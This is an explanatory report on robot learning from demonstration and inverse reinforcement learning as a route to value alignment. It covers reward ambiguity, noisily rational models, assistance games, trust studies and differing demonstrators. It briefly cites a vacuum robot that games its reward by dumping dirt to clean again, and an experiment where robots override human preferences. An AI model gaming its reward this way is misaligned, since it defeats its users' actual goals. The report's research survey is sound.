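# Robot Learning from Demonstration as a Route to Value Alignment, and the Problem of Differing Users

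## What does it mean for a robot to learn values from demonstrations?

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, teaches a robot a task by showing it how the task is done. A demonstrator performs the task one or more times, the robot records what happened, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a rule for acting. This spares engineers from programming each movement by hand. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) count it among the most widely used ways of training robots in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on a Stanford course. The newest general-purpose robot models also depend on it. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, typically learn from large collections of demonstrations (*LA4VLA*, 2026). *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) compares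 model designs by training them on 7,000 hours of robot data.

Some researchers want robots to learn a demonstrator's goals as well as the skill being demonstrated. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup also reveals something about what she is trying to achieve and avoid, and a robot that learned this could apply it in situations nobody had demonstrated. In robotics, "learning values" usually means inferring people's objectives from their behaviour, and "values" seldom refers to moral values.

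People demonstrate in three main ways. In kinesthetic teaching, the person guides the robot's arm through the motion by hand. *ATG-MoE* (2026), a paper on assembly robots, says this method is intuitive and lets the robot reproduce the motion accurately. But it is hard physical work, and the survey *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) adds that it can take a long time and can damage delicate sensors, so it requires skilled demonstrators, who are scarce. In teleoperation, the person steers the robot from a distance with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a similar device. In passive observation, the person does the task while cameras or a motion-capture suit record it. This method is the easiest for the person, but the robot has the most trouble learning from it because human and robot arms bend differently and look different on camera. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026)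 explains that plain imitation of human video fails for this reason, and that the robot needs some mapping from the human body to its own.

### A mug, a desk and a laptop

A robot carrying coffee near a laptop is a common example in this field. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) uses it to explain how a robot could learn from a person who pushes its arm, and *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) builds an experiment around it. In a home version, a robot has to carry a full mug across a table to its owner's desk. The short route passes over an open laptop, and the long route goes around it.

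Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making choices one after another. A state describes everything relevant at one moment. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, it was 19 numbers giving the positions and rotations of the robot's gripper, the table, the laptop and the person. An action is what the robot does next, such as moving the mug ten centimetres to the left. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, such as a single trip across the table. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

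The reward function represents what the person wants by scoring states and actions. Suppose each step loses one point, because the owner likes her coffee hot, and a step over the laptop loses five more, because the mug might spill. If the short route takes three steps, one of them over the laptop, it scores −3 − 5 = −8. If the long route takes six steps and avoids the laptop, it scores −6, which is 2 points better.

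A last ingredient is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point lost one step later counts as 0.9 of a point, and a point lost two steps later as 0.81. The extra steps of the long route come late, so they now weigh less, and if the short route crosses the laptop on its second step the long route's lead grows to about 2.5 points. (The rest of the example leaves discounting out.)

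In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and the robot searches by trial and error for the policy that collects the most reward. The reward function is hard to write correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. A reward for driving is even harder to write, because a driver balances many considerations at once and can't easily specify how much weight each one gets. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) gives this as a reason to learn from an expert's driving instead.

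### Copying the action or inferring the reward

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning. The algorithm fits a policy to the recorded pairs of state and action so that it predicts the demonstrator's action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. Suppose the owner guides the arm along the long route twenty times, always passing to the left of the laptop, which never moves. The cloned policy learns to swing left halfway across the table. If she later puts the laptop on the left side, the arm may well carry the mug over it.

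Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function. From the same twenty trips, the algorithm might infer a small penalty for each step and a large one for passing over the laptop. When the laptop moves, the robot uses the same reward function to plan a new route around the other side. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) argues for IRL on these grounds: a copied policy depends on the surroundings in which the robot learned it, and small changes can break it, while a reward function transfers to new surroundings. Ng and Russell, quoted in the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), made the older argument that the reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does. For example, "keep coffee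 off the laptop" is shorter than a list of what to do at every point on every possible table.

The contrast is smaller in practice than in theory. A clone that has seen the laptop in fifty different places may learn to avoid it without an explicit reward function, and the big robot models of 2026 rely on this kind of variety. IRL also has a weakness, which is that it depends entirely on inferring the right reward.

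In the formal IRL problem, an algorithm is given a decision process's states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and starting conditions, but not its reward function. It also gets a set of demonstrated trajectories and must find a reward function that explains them. Gombolay, in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (2024), places this reward function "in the human teacher's mind". Ng and Russell gave the problem an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and first characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal.

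Many different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, a problem researchers call reward ambiguity. The owner's trips along the long route fit a dislike of coffee over the laptop, but they fit equally well if she dislikes the middle of the table or likes the mug to pass near the window. Hwang and colleagues note that a robot could even conclude from one demonstration that the person enjoys curved paths. The demonstrations also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, because doubling every reward doesn't change which route is best. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every route then ties for best. The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly", but the basic statement of the problem doesn't exclude them.

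Watching for longer does not solve this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour cannot determine the reward. The robot's mistakes appear later, in a new situation. In an example from Losey and O'Malley, a person pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop next to a table, and the robot learns to avoid both, although the person may be happy for it to carry coffee over the table.

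### People who mostly pick what they prefer

One early remedy was to choose the reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. This works badly with real people because, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argued in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, when a demonstrator is imperfect there is often no single reward function that makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. If the owner takes the long route nine times and cuts across the laptop once, no reward function makes both choices clearly the best.

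The usual answer is to drop the assumption of perfect choice. In the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, people choose better options more often, and the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two routes that means

P(long) = exp(beta × value of long) / [exp(beta × value of long) + exp(beta × value of short)]

and dividing top and bottom by the first term leaves

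P(long) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × D))

where D is how much more the person values the long route than the short one. Beta, the rationality parameter, expresses how reliably she picks the better option. With beta = 1 and the D of 2 from the point scores above, P(long) is 0.88. At beta = 0 she tosses a coin, and at beta = 3 she takes the long route more than 99 times in 100.

A robot learns by using this formula in reverse, inferring the owner's rewards from her choices. Suppose it starts with two equally likely accounts of her rewards. In the first, crossing the laptop subtracts an extra five points, and D is 2. In the second, it subtracts only one point, so the short route scores −4, the long route scores −6, and D is −2. The long route has a probability of 0.88 under the first account and 0.12 under the second, so after seeing her take it once, the robot should assign the first account a probability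 of 88%. After a second such trip, the probability rises to 98%. The model also rules out the trivial solution of zero reward everywhere, because that would make D zero and predict an even split between the routes, which nine long trips out of ten contradict.

Some ambiguity remains because beta and D enter the formula only as a product. Nine trips out of ten fix that product at about 2.2 but don't fix beta and D separately, so someone who cares a little and steers precisely can leave the same record as someone who cares a lot and steers badly.

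Maximum entropy IRL, the method of Ziebart and colleagues, extends the idea from two options to all possible trajectories. They assume that the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, for instance the number of steps and the number of laptop crossings. They then look for a probability distribution over paths whose average feature counts match those in the demonstrations. Many distributions do, and they take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that shows no preference among paths beyond what the match requires. It has the form

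P(trajectory) = exp(reward of trajectory) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. (The formula is exact when actions have certain outcomes. For uncertain ones they use an approximation.) The fitting itself is easy to picture. If the owner crosses the laptop in one trip out of ten, the algorithm raises the laptop's cost until the model also crosses it one time in ten. With a step cost of one point, it stops at a laptop cost of about 5.2.

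But a laptop cost of 2.2 with no step cost fits the same trips equally well, as does a laptop cost of 8.2 with a step cost of two. Maximum entropy selects a distribution over paths, but part of the reward remains undetermined until the robot sees the owner choose on tables where the detour is longer or shorter.

Ziebart and colleagues use an example of three equally good routes between two points to show why scoring whole trajectories matters. Their model, maximum entropy IRL, gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential rule separately at each fork gives half to the route that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the two that split later. They tested both models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Maximum entropy IRL predicted routes that overlapped with the drivers' actual routes for 79% of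 the distance, compared with 77% for the fork-by-fork model and 72% for the assumption that drivers take the fastest road. The gains in prediction are modest, and the overlap figures can't establish whether the fitted costs are what the drivers cared about.

### What counts as alignment

A robot with the right reward function might still do the job in a way its owner dislikes. Gombolay's 2024 paper distinguishes behaviour alignment from value alignment. Behaviour alignment means that the robot's policy produces the actions the person would want from it, given what it observes. Value alignment means that the robot has inferred the correct description of the outcomes the person wants. Gombolay calls behaviour alignment "means-driven" and value alignment "outcome-driven", and a robot needs both. A cloned policy that always swings the mug to the left is aligned in behaviour as long as the laptop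 stays put, though it has no representation of spills. A robot that has correctly inferred how bad a wet laptop would be for its owner, but moves the mug fast past the owner's ear to avoid the laptop, is aligned in value but not in behaviour.

The line between the two depends on what the reward function includes. Hwang and colleagues include the mug's distance from the person's face among the features their simulated users care about, which makes the whipping mug a bad outcome like any other.

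Other papers define value alignment differently. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as ensuring that a system's objectives match those of its users. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to having the robot simply adopt the human's desires as its own. A robot that watches its owner in the morning can infer a desire for coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" They want it to maximise the human's reward, and they model this as a cooperative game in which only the human knows what that reward is. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) treats value alignment as the degree to which the goals of human and robot agree within a task. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) gives a strict yes-or-no definition, in which a robot is exactly aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal under its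 reward function is also optimal under the human's. A robot with the reward of zero fails this test because, although that reward is consistent with the owner's preference for the long route, it also makes the trip over the laptop optimal.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and found the definitions "diverse and often shallow", where any were given. Articles also used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and the reviewers suggest keeping them apart. Values are the most general and abstract, goals are values applied to a particular context, and preferences rank the options. On the coffee run, respect for other people's property would be a value, getting the mug to the desk without wetting the laptop would be a goal, and choosing the long route over the short one would be a preference. In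 these terms, most robots learn preferences and some goals from demonstrations.

IRL does not determine whether the values it learns are morally good. Suppose the robot's owner detests her flatmate, so she guides the mug over the flatmate's laptop and tips it out. An IRL algorithm will fit a high reward for spilling as readily as a high penalty, and the resulting robot matches its user's objectives perfectly by the definition of Fisac and colleagues. McKinlay and colleagues describe a common division of labour between technical alignment, which means getting a system to follow some set of values, and normative alignment, which means deciding what those values should be. Reward learning is part of technical alignment.

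### How demonstrators differ

So far, the coffee-run example has involved only one owner. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single reward function to 25 drivers and called it the drivers' "collective utility function". Gombolay objects that robot-learning research typically treats people as oracles, when even experts at the same task work in diverse and imperfect ways. These differences between demonstrators, or user heterogeneity, come in three kinds, and each changes the coffee run differently.

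People can have different goals, and therefore different reward functions. Ruth, the owner so far, sets the penalty for crossing the laptop at five points. Omar, who has an old laptop and a meeting in two minutes, sets it at one. Under the noisily rational model with beta = 1, Ruth takes the long route 88% of the time and Omar 12%. In Losey and O'Malley's notation, the weights in the reward function vary from one user to the next. Even a small task allows many different preferences. Hwang and colleagues describe their mug delivery by five features, including the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the mug. Each simulated user can want more of a feature, want less of it or not care, which yields 242 different preferences.

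People can also pursue the same goal with different strategies. Helen and Ruth both want to keep the laptop dry, but Helen puts a lid on the mug and goes straight across. Chen and colleagues give the example of tennis, where everybody plays to win, but some players rush the net after serving while others wait to counter-punch. They divide the reward function into a task reward, which all demonstrators share, and a strategy reward, which is specific to one way of doing the task.

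People also differ in skill. Pete agrees with Ruth about everything, including the lid and the route, but he is steering the arm with a joystick for the first time and the mug keeps drifting over the corner of the laptop. Losey and O'Malley stress that guiding an arm with many joints is difficult, so a demonstration can fall well short of what the person intended. In the noisily rational model, Pete has the same D as Ruth but a lower beta. If his beta is 0.5, he manages the long route only 73% of the time.

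Recordings of Omar in a hurry, Helen with her lid and Pete with his joystick can all show the same thing, a mug passing over a laptop, unless the robot's state includes the lid. If we fit the noisily rational model to all the recordings as if they came from one person, it can account for those crossings only by lowering the penalty for passing over the laptop or by lowering beta.

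## Why might demonstrations align a robot with human values?

The argument for learning values from demonstrations has four premises:

1. Engineers who write reward functions by hand often get them wrong.
2. People can show what they want even when they cannot specify it.
3. What people do is evidence of what they want.
4. An inferred reward function carries over to new situations better than copied actions do.

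If all four hold, a robot that watches Ruth carry her coffee should learn a better description of her wishes than an engineer could write, and that description should still apply if her desk is rearranged. Whether a robot ought to act on those wishes is a separate, ethical question.

Much of the evidence that rewards are hard to write by hand comes from engineers' experience. Drawing on their own robots and conversations with people in industry, Abbeel and Ng (2004) report that engineers usually tweak a reward function until the robot does what they had in mind. The paper calls this a serious barrier to using reinforcement learning. It adds that the true reward for driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but a robot needs it as a function of lanes, speeds and distances. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote an earlier warning from the mathematician Norbert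 Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that if we cannot easily interfere with a machine, we need to be certain we have given it the goal we actually want. These difficulties favour demonstrations only if inferring a reward goes wrong less often, or less badly, than writing one. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, point out that inference needs a model of how people behave, and that specifying that model may be as hard as specifying the objective, or harder.

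Abbeel and Ng gave the second premise as their reason for learning from an expert's driving, and they tested the method in a simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. Their algorithm reproduced all five, as far as they could judge by eye. The premise assumes that the person can do the task well with the controls she has, and that the robot records whatever matters to her. Pete can't yet steer well enough with his joystick, and a robot that doesn't record the lid will misread Helen's route.

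Imperfect behaviour can still be evidence of what people want. The noisily rational model assumes only that people are more likely to choose better options than worse ones, so an occasional mistake does little harm to the robot's inference. But the robot needs a correct model of how people's choices depend on what they want. It cannot separate a person's reward from her way of planning by observing behaviour alone, and some drivers don't want a car to drive the way they do. Later sections discuss both problems.

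Abbeel and Ng base the claim about new situations on a presupposition of reinforcement learning as a whole, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their experiment supports it only indirectly. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where a few regions carried rewards, their method came close to the expert's score after far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied actions. However, their method used a planner with a model of how the grid worked, while the simplest copying method moved at random in any square the demonstrations had not covered. The test also took place on the same grid as the demonstrations, so it measured how much the robot could learn from little data rather than how well a reward function transfers.

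### Doing as well as the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng proved that a robot can do almost as well as the demonstrator, by the demonstrator's own standards, without finding out what those standards are. The robot can't tell which of many reward functions is the person's, but this ambiguity doesn't matter for that purpose.

Like maximum entropy IRL, their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as steps and laptop crossings. Add up each feature over a run, discounting later steps, and average over many runs. This gives a list of feature totals for the robot and another for the demonstrator. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected score is the same weighted sum of its feature totals. With w for the weights and μ for the totals,

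robot's score − demonstrator's score = w · (μ_robot − μ_demonstrator)

where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add them up". By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about vectors, such a product is never larger than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together. So if w has length at most 1, and the two lists of totals lie within a distance e of each other,

|robot's score − demonstrator's score| ≤ 1 × e = e

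This holds whatever the weights are. The limit on their length only fixes the scale on which we count points.

Ruth's ten trips, nine by the long route and one across the laptop, average 5.7 steps and 0.1 crossings, again without discounting. A robot that always takes the long route has totals of 6 steps and 0 crossings, so its distance from Ruth's averages is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32. Its score is therefore within 0.32 of Ruth's under any weights of length 1 or less. For somebody who minds only the steps, at one point each, the robot does 0.3 points worse than Ruth. Ruth's own weights of −1 and −5 have a length of about 5.1, so on her scale the limit is about 1.6 points. The actual difference is 0.2 points in the robot's favour, because it never repeats her one lapse.

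To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and then alternates between two steps. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a lead of more than e. The robot can then draw one of the policies at random before each run, with odds that bring its average totals close to the demonstrator's, or an engineer can look through them and choose one.

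Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the demonstrator's totals. For k features, a discount factor γ and a permitted failure probability δ, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (e(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With two features, a discount factor of 0.9, an allowed error e of half a point and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 7,000 demonstrations. This estimate is very conservative, and two minutes of demonstration were enough in the driving simulator.

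The algorithm may achieve the guaranteed performance with the wrong reward function. In one of the five driving styles, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned policy did much the same, but its weights gave collisions a slightly positive value, even though the driver wasn't trying to collide. The error made no visible difference on that simulated highway, but it might on another road, and the proof covers only the surroundings and starting positions used in the demonstrations. If Ruth buys a bigger table, nobody knows what her feature totals would be there. The guarantee therefore doesn't support the premise about new situations, which still depends on finding the right reward.

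The robot is also measured against what the person did, even if they did it badly. Pete meant to avoid the laptop but crossed it on 27% of his trips, and a robot that matches his totals will cross it just as often.

Two further conditions matter for robots with many users. First, the features must include everything the true reward depends on. If they leave out something worth at most r points per state, the possible loss grows in proportion to r, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it can reach 20r. Second, the totals must come from one person. If Ruth and Omar contribute equal numbers of recordings, their totals average out to those of someone who crosses the laptop half the time. The proof still holds for this average, but the average describes neither of them. A robot that matches it scores −7 by Ruth's weights, while her own trips average −6.24. By Omar's weights it scores −5, while his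 trips average −4.24.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

The demonstrators in this proof act as if nobody were learning from them, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a flaw in IRL as a route to value alignment. Making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and let the robot try. IRL does not allow for such teaching because it assumes that the person is simply doing the task.

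Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the whole encounter as a game for two players. Later papers also call it an assistance game. It runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a starting state and the parameters of the human's reward function. The human sees the parameters. The robot knows only how likely each possibility is.
2. On every turn, both players observe the state, choose an action and see what the other one did.
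3. Both earn the same reward, which depends on the human's true parameters. The robot does not see the score.
4. The state changes and the next turn begins.

The shared reward gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed separately. The human gets more reward when the robot knows what she wants.

A small example shows why a person demonstrating a task should sometimes teach the robot instead of just acting on her preference. She makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is just acting on her preference would infer that she prefers staples, by an unknown amount, and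 make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution of this game, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone working without a robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a person steering a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. The teacher visited the other rewarding areas as well. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert behaviour,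 because the robot learns better when they do.

The robot should stay uncertain as long as the evidence leaves room for doubt. In the earlier example, it might give equal odds to the two accounts of Ruth's rewards, in which crossing the laptop loses an extra five points or only one. The long route scores −6 either way. The short route scores −8 or −4, which also averages −6. If the robot first asks Ruth which account is right, it can take the long route in the first case and the short route in the second, for an average of −5, so asking gains the team one point. If the robot is already sure of one account, the same calculation gives no value to asking or to Ruth's corrections.

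*The Specification Trap* (2025) grants that this handles uncertainty better than other approaches but objects that it doesn't go far enough. The robot is uncertain about which utility function (scoring of outcomes) the person has, but it assumes she has one. If Ruth has no settled trade-off between hot coffee and a dry laptop, the robot will keep estimating a number that doesn't exist.

Games in which each player holds private information are extremely hard to solve in general. This one is easier because only the human's reward is hidden, so a planner needs to track only the state of the world and the probabilities the robot assigns to the possible rewards. But the optimal solution assumes that the human and robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible" with real people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*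 (2026) replaces this agreement with repeated interaction. The pair reaches near-optimal play, provided that the human as well as the assistant follows an efficient learning rule.

### Robots that expect a lesson

Fisac and colleagues replaced the perfectly rational human of this game with a noisily rational one. The probability of a human action is proportional to

exp(beta × Q)

where Q is the best total that the team can expect after that action, given the true goal and the robot's current belief. Because Q depends on the robot's belief, an action that corrects a mistaken belief gets a higher value, so the human behaves pedagogically, which means that she chooses actions partly for what they teach. The robot interprets her actions with the same formula. They call this reading pragmatic, as when a listener works out what a speaker meant from what she chose to say. Each side's behaviour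 depends on the other's, and the algorithm looks for a pair of strategies that fit together.

In their example, a woman wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A robot running ordinary IRL learns too little from this to work out the recipe. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach at this point, so it switches to soup. With four possible recipes and a beta of 5, the pragmatic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary IRL. At a beta of 1, the human was so erratic that the figures fell to 29% and 24%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, go further for a restricted class of games, in which pragmatic and pedagogic reasoning settles the goal in a single step. The standard inference method can do only so well in these games,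 because some actions look equivalent if one considers only the task. They checked this on a simple block-building example.

All of this requires the human and the robot to share a convention. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red and a blue button used to request a red or a blue object. Pressing the blue button to request the red object works perfectly well if both sides expect it, and the mathematics alone doesn't rule it out.

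A robot can mistake a person who isn't teaching for a teacher, or the reverse, and Milli and Dragan compared these two errors. Suppose a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and has to infer whether the grass is allowed too. If both are allowed, a literal person, who simply wants to get somewhere, picks either at random, while a pedagogic person always picks the grass to show that it is allowed. Now someone walks on the pavement. If the robot began with even odds and assumes the person is literal, it raises the probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unfounded if the person is in fact literal.

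They proved that the second error is never the less costly one, in any game where human and robot share a payoff. The proof takes three steps:

- The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal robot.
- A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, because teaching that robot is what she is trying to do.
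- The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so that pair does at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore ranks in the middle, and a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching comes last.

Milli and Dragan then used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Each participant moved across a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half of the design, people were asked only to score points. In the other half, they also knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, it did worst when it assumed the person was teaching but the person was literal, meaning they were only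 trying to score points. When people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed they were literal still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that people differ. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of those who had a learner to teach, and the rest looked more like people simply doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real people must depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. A model can get better at predicting behaviour whose meaning was already clear while getting worse at interpreting ambiguous behaviour.

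This is a strong objection to the 97% result in the cooking game, where the simulated cook behaved exactly as the robot assumed. The argument for human teaching still holds, because a literal robot also does at least as well with a teacher as without one. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots simple enough that people find them easy to teach.

Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), question another assumption of earlier versions, that the human can work out more or less directly what the robot currently believes. She needs to know this to teach well, but here she has only an estimate, which she updates by watching the robot. The algorithm represents her estimate as 100 guesses at the robot's belief. After each robot action, it gives more weight to the guesses that would have made that action likely, then draws a new set of guesses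 in proportion to the weights. The human therefore has to align with the robot's belief while the robot aligns with her goal.

In simulated cooking and navigation tasks, this method earned more reward than three other algorithms, most clearly when there were more recipes. A further test measured the two kinds of alignment separately. The human's estimate of the robot's belief became accurate after about 80 steps at a beta of 10, 140 at 5, and 260 at 1, but never settled at 0.5. Yet the robot's final estimate of the human's goal was more accurate at a beta of 5 than at 10. Li and colleagues infer that people who choose almost perfectly produce fewer instructive actions, and that knowing what the robot believes is not enough to correct it.

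The extension makes the simulated teacher more realistic but changes the robot less. When the robot interprets an action, it still substitutes its own belief for the human's estimate, assuming the two will eventually match. Every human in these tests was simulated, so Milli and Dragan's question about how real people teach remains open.

### Trust and team performance

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested whether a robot that adapts to a person's values is a better partner. Each student in the study searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, the student could send in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or walk straight in and risk losing health. A second robot recommended one or the other. It inferred the student's values, meaning the weight they gave to health relative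 to time, from their choices while the two worked together.

Each participant did three missions with three versions of the adviser. One assumed that the person shared its weights. Another learned the person's weights but used them only to predict the person's trust and choices. The third, adaptive version learned the weights and adopted them. In the first experiment, with 30 students, learning started from an estimate based on earlier participants from the same population. In the second, with 24 others, it started with no information about people's weights.

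| | Assumes shared weights | Learns, keeps its own | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed start:** average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed start:** average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

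When the robot started with an uninformed estimate of people's values, adapting to each person greatly raised trust and agreement and lowered reported workload. When it started with an estimate from earlier students, adapting had no effect on trust, and people were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on one that never learned (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and colleagues suspect that the robot's adjustments made it seem unpredictable. They attribute the lack of benefit to their participants, students at one university who mostly put health first, so the estimate already fitted most of them. In a more varied group, it would fit fewer people, and learning each person's values could help more.

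Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. This is surprising because performance was scored using each person's own stated weights, which should favour a robot that adopts them. One likely reason is that participants could see the threat level and made the final decision, so they often chose sensibly whatever the robot recommended. Performance also varied widely between people, and with 24 or 30 participants the experiments could easily have missed a modest gain.

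*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* reports on the same 24 people as the second experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. It adds a simulation in which mismatched values reduced trust mainly when threats were common. Even with matching values, trust stayed low when the human and robot were both extremely cautious, because the robot planned for the average outcome and the simulated human judged it by what actually happened. At most sites nothing happened, so the caution looked like wasted time.

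There is some evidence that human-robot teams can perform worse when the robot misjudges the person. A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) paired risk-seeking and risk-averse people with robots that assumed either the right or the wrong attitude to risk. When the robot's assumption was wrong, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with human participants. But a robot can adapt to people without always obeying them. McKinlay and colleagues describe an experiment in which robots could override human preferences. Teams did better when the robot adjusted to how cooperative the person was than when it just complied.

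*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) examined whether robots should also explain themselves. Each of the 135 participants commanded three robot scouts that had to cross a dangerous map. Participants were given priorities, such as saving time or collecting resources, and the scouts had to infer these from which proposals the participants accepted or rejected. A third of the participants saw only the proposals, a third also got a brief reason for each one, and a third got a fuller explanation that covered the drawbacks and the scouts' current estimate of the priorities.

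The explanations helped the scouts learn. The rank correlation between inferred and true priorities, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, though the difference between brief and full was not significant. People's understanding of the scouts improved over the game only if they got explanations, and improved most with full ones. Trust did not differ between the groups, possibly because the scouts always reached their destination whatever they had learned. Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance to future work.

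## Do many different demonstrators make values harder or easier to learn?

So far, this report has considered robots that learn from one person. A robot that serves a whole household or learns from a large dataset has many demonstrators. The simplest way to combine their demonstrations is pooling, or training one model on all of them as if they came from the same person. Pooling can produce a policy that no demonstrator would choose and a reward function that no demonstrator holds. But if the demonstrators differ in the right way, the robot can also identify a reward function that it couldn't pin down by watching one person, however long it watched.

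### Left, right or straight ahead

Suppose a robot has to drive round an obstacle directly in front of it. Half the demonstrators steer left, which counts as −1, and half steer right, which counts as +1. Behaviour cloning by least squares picks the steering command a with the smallest average squared error:

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The minimum is at a = 0, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle. By this measure, steering left has an error of 2 and crashing has an error of 1. Recording more people doesn't help, because the formula stays the same. If 70% of them steer left, the minimum moves to −0.4, a partial turn that may still clip the obstacle.

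The same thing happens whenever a situation allows several good actions. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with very different joint angles. The average of those angles may not be a valid solution. *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, a master's thesis (Chen, 2020), describes two ways a model with a single peak can go wrong. The model either settles on one option and ignores the rest, or spreads to cover them all and puts its peak in the middle, where no demonstrator acts.

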